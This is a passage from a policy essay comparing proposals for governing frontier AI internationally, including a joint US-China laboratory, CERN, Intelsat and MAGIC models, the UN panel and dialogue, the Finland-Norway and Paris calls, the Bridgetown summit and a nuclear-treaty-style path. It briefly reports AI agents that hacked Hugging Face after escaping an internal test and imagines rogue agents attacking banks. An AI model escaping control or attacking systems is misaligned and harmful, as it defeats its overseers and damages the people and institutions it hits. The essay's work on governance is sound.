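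Sharing AI also does not make it safe. Goldstein and Salib hope that a joint laboratory would be more careful because it would be under less pressure. But it would also combine the best researchers of both countries with more money than any company has, so it might reach superintelligence sooner. Someone who mainly fears loss of control would want the laboratory's charter to set out when work must stop.

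### CERN, Intelsat and a single consortium

Other plans for joint development are modeled on existing organizations. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve European member states. Its members pay according to national income, have one vote each, and share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. A "CERN for AI" appeals to smaller countries for the same reason. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, which its members can accept because a newly discovered particle has no military use. A laboratory that published how to build a superintelligence would give that ability to everyone. The model therefore suits AI safety research much better than research on making AI more powerful. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and class a CERN for AI among the strategies that aim at a monopoly.

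Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to the present situation because one member was far ahead. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American member, Comsat, held about 61 percent at first and managed the satellites. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 percent of the votes. The United States had accepted a smaller share of the power in exchange for a worldwide network, and an American-led AGI project would require roughly the same concession. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model for governing AGI.

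Intelsat's history also contains two warnings. The United States, which controlled the rockets, agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only as experiments, not as commercial competitors to Intelsat. This helped persuade the Europeans to build their own rocket, much as chip controls have encouraged Huawei. The Soviet Union stayed out and organized a separate network, Intersputnik. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for a leader sharing a technology with its friends and customers, but not with its main rival.

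The most sweeping plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, share the benefits among themselves, and let companies build narrower systems.

| | Members | Who decides | Can others build the same thing? |
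|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | The United States and China | Unspecified | Yes, but the laboratory has to stay ahead |
| CERN | Mostly European states | One vote per state | Yes |
| Intelsat | At first, the United States and ten others | Votes by investment | Members had to consult Intelsat first |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | The members | No |

MAGIC would deal with outside competitors directly, but through a worldwide ban. The ban would require everything the draft treaty requires, including inspectors and penalties, and MAGIC would also need a jointly run laboratory. Hausenloy and his colleagues left open how to get governments to accept the ban.

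### Leaks, companies and a monopoly in new hands

Goldstein and Salib treat leaks between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, since the two countries are supposed to advance together. But the researchers would also take home methods that either government could use in a secret project. Leaks to anyone else would be more serious, and thieves would have more places to try with two governments and two sets of staff. However, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model now if it wanted to, so Washington might be giving up less than it appears to.

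The largest gap in the plan is control of the laboratory. Goldstein and Salib do not say who would appoint the director or decide that a model was safe to use. If each government had a veto, the laboratory could stall during any quarrel over Taiwan while private companies overtook it. If neither had one, each would worry about being outvoted on a matter of national survival. The country that hosted the main data center could also seize it in a crisis. To guard against this, the partners could put half the chips in each country, though this would be less efficient, and each could keep a copy of every model. A breakup would then leave them evenly matched.

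The companies would have their own objections. OpenAI's investors did not fund it to share its technology with a Chinese competitor, and a forced merger would end up in court. Companies left outside the joint laboratory would compete with it for researchers, and it might not stay ahead of them for long. If the two governments stopped them, they would abolish most of a private industry, and customers who now choose among several suppliers would have only the official one.

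If a joint laboratory succeeded, the rest of the world would face two dominant powers rather than the risk of one. Russia would be the most dangerous outsider. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it cannot hope to compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might even prefer preventive war. A laboratory built to stop two rivals from attacking each other's projects could therefore become a target itself. Admitting Russia and others would reduce that risk, but each new member would be another government to satisfy and another possible source of leaks.

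So the founders would have to settle nearly everything that makes a treaty difficult, including chips, inspections and the treatment of outside projects, and then run a company together. A smaller laboratory that worked only on safety and had no frontier models would need little more than a budget and visas. The United States and China could start one without changing export controls, but their reasons for racing would remain.

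## UN and coalition proposals compared with great-power agreements

The United States or China would have to start nearly every arrangement described so far, but other governments have been trying to start without them. Between September and November 2026, these governments issued two joint declarations on frontier AI, heard from the heads of AI companies in the UN Security Council, and were asked to write a worldwide framework within a year. None of this is legally binding, and neither great power signed either declaration when it appeared.

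### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a common account of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 UN members, first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said afterwards that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

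In June the panel warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of malicious people, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, the panel described current safeguards as "unravelling". It has also pointed out that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages that their developers rarely test, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Countries that test models in their own languages would therefore learn of problems that American and Chinese developers can easily miss.

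Neither body can inspect a company or order it to do anything, but the panel could still affect the race between the two powers. In the invented two-state example, both governments race if either one doubts the danger. Evidence that both accepted would make such doubt less likely. However, the American government, which has the most advanced AI, is also the most hostile to the UN's involvement.

### The call by Finland and Norway

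On September 21, 2026, at the start of the General Assembly's annual week of speeches, Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The official text lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Other counts gave 21 or 22 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan's president also signed, two months after his country helped found WAICO in Shanghai, so at least one government was willing to join both efforts.

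The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

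The first request needs national laws behind it, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors, and the two countries that train nearly all frontier models did not sign. The third request is more ambitious than anything in China's published plans for WAICO because it mentions verification, but the leaders agreed only to explore the idea. They named no thresholds, and if a company crossed one, a meeting of states would not by itself stop it.

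Britain, France, Japan and India were also not among the call's first supporters, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By November 20 the call had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. A declaration can gain supporters this quickly partly because governments give up so little by signing it.

### The companies at the Security Council

Two days after the call, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a meeting convened by France. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control. He and Altman also asked the world to keep power over AI from ending up with one company or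 one country. That request is close to non-dominance and very different from the coalition with military superiority that Amodei had proposed two years earlier, although he still wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

The great powers' answers were discouraging. The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides, and complained that some powers, which he did not name, were seeking "digital hegemony".

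The United States objected to any new global structure, while China objected to exclusive ones. An institution open to every UN member would meet China's stated objection, but China had not signed the declaration that proposed one.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it is far smaller than the General Assembly and includes the United States, China and India. But it works by consensus, so an American administration that wants no new rules can block them there too.

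Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organization that campaigns against dangerous AI, thought governments should not wait for one another. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he called on every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work (such as AI that improves itself), and bar companies that refuse from its market. Such laws would bind companies without a treaty, but their effect would depend heavily on the size of the market. The European Union could plausibly make a developer change its behavior, but Moldova would probably lose more than the developer by shutting it out.

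### The Paris Call

Both governments and companies signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The Dutch version also includes verification among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian version does not.

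The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential channel and accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. Developers promise to be able to shut down any model under their control, even one they are still training or using only internally. This promise is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test, but it doesn't cover models that outsiders have downloaded. For those models, the developers only acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards.

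Developers also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without settling who decides what is appropriate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA is right, although outsiders can at least see whether a company breaks a promise to publish test results.

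The membership has large gaps. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did Meta, any Chinese company, or Google, which owns the most AI compute. Still, three leading American developers accepted commitments that their government had declined, so a coalition can include some frontier developers without the US government.

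Macron has suggested enforcing the declaration by making market access conditional on accepting its principles. A government can block a foreign company's online service fairly easily, but it can hardly stop people from using an open-weight model. The rule would therefore affect closed American models the most and the Chinese models that anyone can download the least. Washington could also retaliate by withholding American models, and a country that depends on them would struggle to make a credible threat to refuse them.

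### A framework within a year

On November 23 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he thought they could start with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he also wanted transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

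Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described the proposal as neither a treaty nor a regulation. He said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. Many have almost no existing capacity, and Gill cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents while low-income countries have six. A rogue AI agent could do a great deal of damage in a country that has no one responsible for detecting it.

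Mottley thought that an AI company should pay compensation if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Compensation would fit her example better. The switch would protect Barbadians from a faulty service they had bought, but it would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. Only the developer or the government of the country where the agent was running could do that.

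For poorer countries, the most concrete proposals concern money and chips. Guterres wants a global fund for building AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that summit participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, companies and charities, to give every country a basic amount of computing power. These proposals compete directly with WAICO's and so far have no budget.

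The summit left out military AI. Guterres raised it at the Security Council the next day, where he again asked for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His speeches also go further than his framework on the speed of development. In September he asked for "responsible pacing", and in Bridgetown he said that models must not advance faster than people's capacity to control them, but the elements he proposed do not include a speed limit.

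### Three designs on paper

Researchers outside government have drawn up designs that either ask for less than a binding treaty or build up to one in stages. The least demanding is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, proposed in the Strategic Foresight Group's report *The Essential Convergence* and summarized by Thomas Greminger in a GCSP article supporting it. States would agree on which risks count as extreme, on minimum safeguards against them, and on how to respond together. Each state would then apply the safeguards through its own institutions. The common definitions could be valuable because the US-China incident channel has no agreed definition of an incident. However, a state could sign the compact and keep racing unless the other states counted racing itself as an extreme risk.

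Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, want a treaty in two stages. In a framework convention, countries first settle their aims and how they will take decisions, then add protocols with specific duties. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The first AI protocol would sort systems by risk:

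- Low-risk AI would need no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI would need a license based on common safety standards.
- Very high-risk AI could exist only inside a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

A political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a body for settling disputes would run the system. A core group could start it, but the rules would eventually have to apply everywhere. The hard part is deciding which level a model belongs to before training it. The draft superintelligence treaty avoids this problem by counting arithmetic operations, but it would also forbid many harmless runs.

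*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the premise that no single body could govern AI alone. It proposes a regime complex, which is a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and no common head. The one for climate policy includes treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds, and coalitions of cities and companies. For AI, separate bodies would assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits and protect collective security. Each could have the members it needed, and many could start without a treaty.

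The Carnegie paper acknowledges that institutions can duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and that a government that dislikes one forum can move to another or found its own. It cites cyberspace, where discord among the major powers left the rules badly split. Its warning about fragmentation has held up well. By the end of 2026 the world had a UN panel and dialogue, WAICO, the Paris Call, the Finland-Norway call and an American-Chinese dialogue, with nobody in charge of them all. Even when such bodies have members all over the world, there may be none with the power to stop a dangerous training run.

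### All the proposals side by side

| Design | Who takes part | What it restricts | Who checks | What follows a breach | What weaker states receive | The leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison's arms control | The United States and China, then others | Unspecified | Eventually an agency like the IAEA | Unspecified | A place in later talks | Stays |
| WAICO | 38 founding states | Nothing so far | Nobody | Nothing | Training, technology, open-source AI | Unaffected |
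| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China lead; others may join | Large training runs, chip clusters, some research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Loss of hardware, sanctions, finally force | Monitored chips, but no seat on the council | Cannot grow |
| Pacing | Companies, then democracies, then China | The speed of development | Evaluators inside companies | Penalties under national law, if passed | Unspecified | Kept, with export controls |
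| MAIM | Rival powers, with no treaty | Bids for dominance | Spies | Sabotage | Nothing | A large lead invites attack |
| Joint laboratory | The United States and China | Projects that could overtake it | Each partner checks the other | Unspecified | Unspecified | Shared |
| UN framework | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing binding | Independent oversight, not yet designed | Nothing | Testing capacity, perhaps a fund and shared chips | Unaffected |
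| Finland-Norway call | 32 states and the European Commission | Release of untested models | Independent evaluators, perhaps an institution later | Unspecified | Expertise and trusted evaluation | A short delay at most |
| Paris Call | 18 governments and 11 companies | Very little | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nothing, unless governments close their markets | Published test results | Unaffected |
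| Compact on extreme risk | Any willing state | Whatever states define as extreme | Unspecified | A collective response | Protection from shared safeguards | Probably unaffected |
| Framework convention | A core group, then every state | AI above agreed levels of risk | An international agency | A ruling from the disputes body | A share of the benefits | Ends where the joint laboratory takes over |

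The regime complex has no row in the table because it would consist of several of these arrangements. Among the arrangements that already have members, those with the most members require the least of them. Only the draft treaty and MAIM specify what would happen to a great power that broke the rules, and in both the last resort is an attack. The framework convention is meant to combine wide membership with strict limits, but no government has adopted it.

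### What two governments could settle

The main argument for starting with an agreement between the United States and China is that they hold most of the world's AI compute. A limit that both accepted would cover almost everything that matters for superintelligence, even if no other country signed.

Two governments can also move quickly once they want the same thing. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in eleven days, after years of failed talks. An agreement between two parties needs only two governments to change their minds, but it can still be slow. Biden and Xi's officials took more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

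An agreement between the two powers might leave other countries facing a duopoly instead of a race. Today Brazil or Indonesia can buy AI from either power, and each power has a reason to offer better terms than the other. Poorer countries have used such rivalries before. After the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union lent the money. If the two powers agreed on who could buy chips and how capable a model could be, this kind of bargaining would mostly end. Together they could impose their will on any third country, as opponents of dominance fear one power could do alone. Guterres argued in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), his July speech in Shanghai, that all of humanity must shape the technology.

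This objection is serious, but small countries already have little say, and people who raise it sometimes compare a duopoly with a world in which those countries have more. In the high-risk version of the two-state example, a race brings a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Kenya would share in the catastrophe but have no chance of winning the race. A country outside the race can therefore gain more from ending it than the racers do, even if it had no part in writing the agreement.

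It also matters whether the rule binds the states that wrote it. If the two powers may not build superintelligence either, the rule limits their power over Kenya as well as Kenya's freedom. If it applies only to others, or if the two can lift it for themselves at will, they have formed a cartel. The draft superintelligence treaty would bind its two leading members, but it does poorly at preventing them from lifting the limit, since they alone would decide when the halt ended.

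### What a body for everyone could settle

Unlike a two-power deal, a UN institution would start with the consent of other countries, whose help the great powers would need to track the world's chips. Smuggled chips pass through third countries, and new chips depend on Dutch machines and South Korean memory. Countries are more likely to help enforce rules they helped to write.

Middle powers also have more leverage than their share of compute suggests, because some of them supply chip-making equipment. The Netherlands, which has signed both the Finland-Norway call and the Paris Call, could in principle join with Japan, another major supplier, in refusing to sell this equipment to any country that rejected inspections. This would be very risky for both countries, because they rely on the United States for their defense, and Washington has so far used their position in the supply chain for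 its own export controls. No government has proposed such a refusal.

Without that kind of pressure, a universal body would probably end up like the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, and it took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and it has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons shameful. That may be a reasonable plan for weapons that have existed for eighty years, but the same approach would be too slow if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

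A UN body would do better with rules that the great powers don't need to accept. Governments can agree on how to test a model before a hospital buys it, or on what to do when an AI agent attacks a bank, whether or not the United States takes part. Those rules would protect people from many of the harms of ordinary AI, but they would do little to stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a superintelligence.

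### Joining the two

An agreement between two powers can become nearly universal, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The other countries couldn't remove the basic inequality that let five states keep nuclear weapons and required everyone else to forgo them. But they won a 25-year time limit, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

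An AI treaty could follow the same course:

1. The United States and China agree on one limit, such as a ceiling on training runs, and on how to inspect each other.
2. They bring the draft to the UN, where other states add their conditions. These might include monitored chips, access to safe models, and a vote on when the limit ends.
3. States that join receive the chips and the models, and states that stay out do not.
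4. An agency checks every member, including the two founders, and the UN's scientific panel advises on when to change the limit.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose much the same order, with a core group adopting the first protocol. Their paper also suggests that weaker states could get better terms if the division of AI's profits is settled early, because rich countries and companies are more likely to accept and keep a promise to share profits that don't exist yet. One such proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies donate profits above a set level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. A company that expects never to earn that much gives up nothing by signing. This is a good reason to settle the division early, although a company that did become that rich would have the money and motive to fight the clause in court.

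The agency is also an old idea. In spring 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported the idea. Within a year, the Carnegie paper reported that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult. The September 2026 call has partly revived that search. A regime complex and a strict treaty are compatible, since one body could control the largest training runs while others dealt with medicine, schools and copyright.

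One of the harder objections to the nuclear precedent comes from non-nuclear states, which complain with some reason that the five nuclear-weapon states never kept their side of the bargain. The promise to disarm had no deadline, and more than half a century later all five still have their weapons. Poorer countries offered a share in AI's benefits will remember this. They could ask for part of that share in advance, in chips and open-weight models that nobody can take back, and for the limit to lapse if the founders fail to deliver the rest.

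A country would also lose more by giving up frontier AI than countries did by giving up nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty could offer reactors to countries that gave up warheads, but the same AI model may be both useful and dangerous. A treaty that kept that model from most countries would hold back their economies as well as their armies, but sharing it with them would spread the danger. Access through a monitored service, where the host can refuse dangerous requests, might be an acceptable compromise. But countries that saw the US government cut off foreign users in June 2026 will want more than one host.

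The nuclear treaty also survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. The world lived with that because a few more arsenals did not let anyone dominate. If superintelligence is as powerful as its believers expect, a single outsider who built it could dominate. India would then be the most worrying country to leave out, because it has a large technology industry and has regarded the nuclear treaty as unfair since 1968. A founding agreement that gave India no vote on the limit would give it a reason to refuse again.

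Finally, when the two superpowers wrote the nuclear treaty, they were asking the rest of the world to accept a position they were already content to keep. Neither the United States nor China has such a position in AI, because each still hopes to lead. They are not ready to give up that aim, and the UN cannot do it for them, but it can prepare the common tests that would come next. If governments met Guterres's deadline and agreed on those tests by November 2027, Washington and Beijing could adopt tests that neither had written, and each would have one less reason to suspect the other of choosing rules to suit itself.
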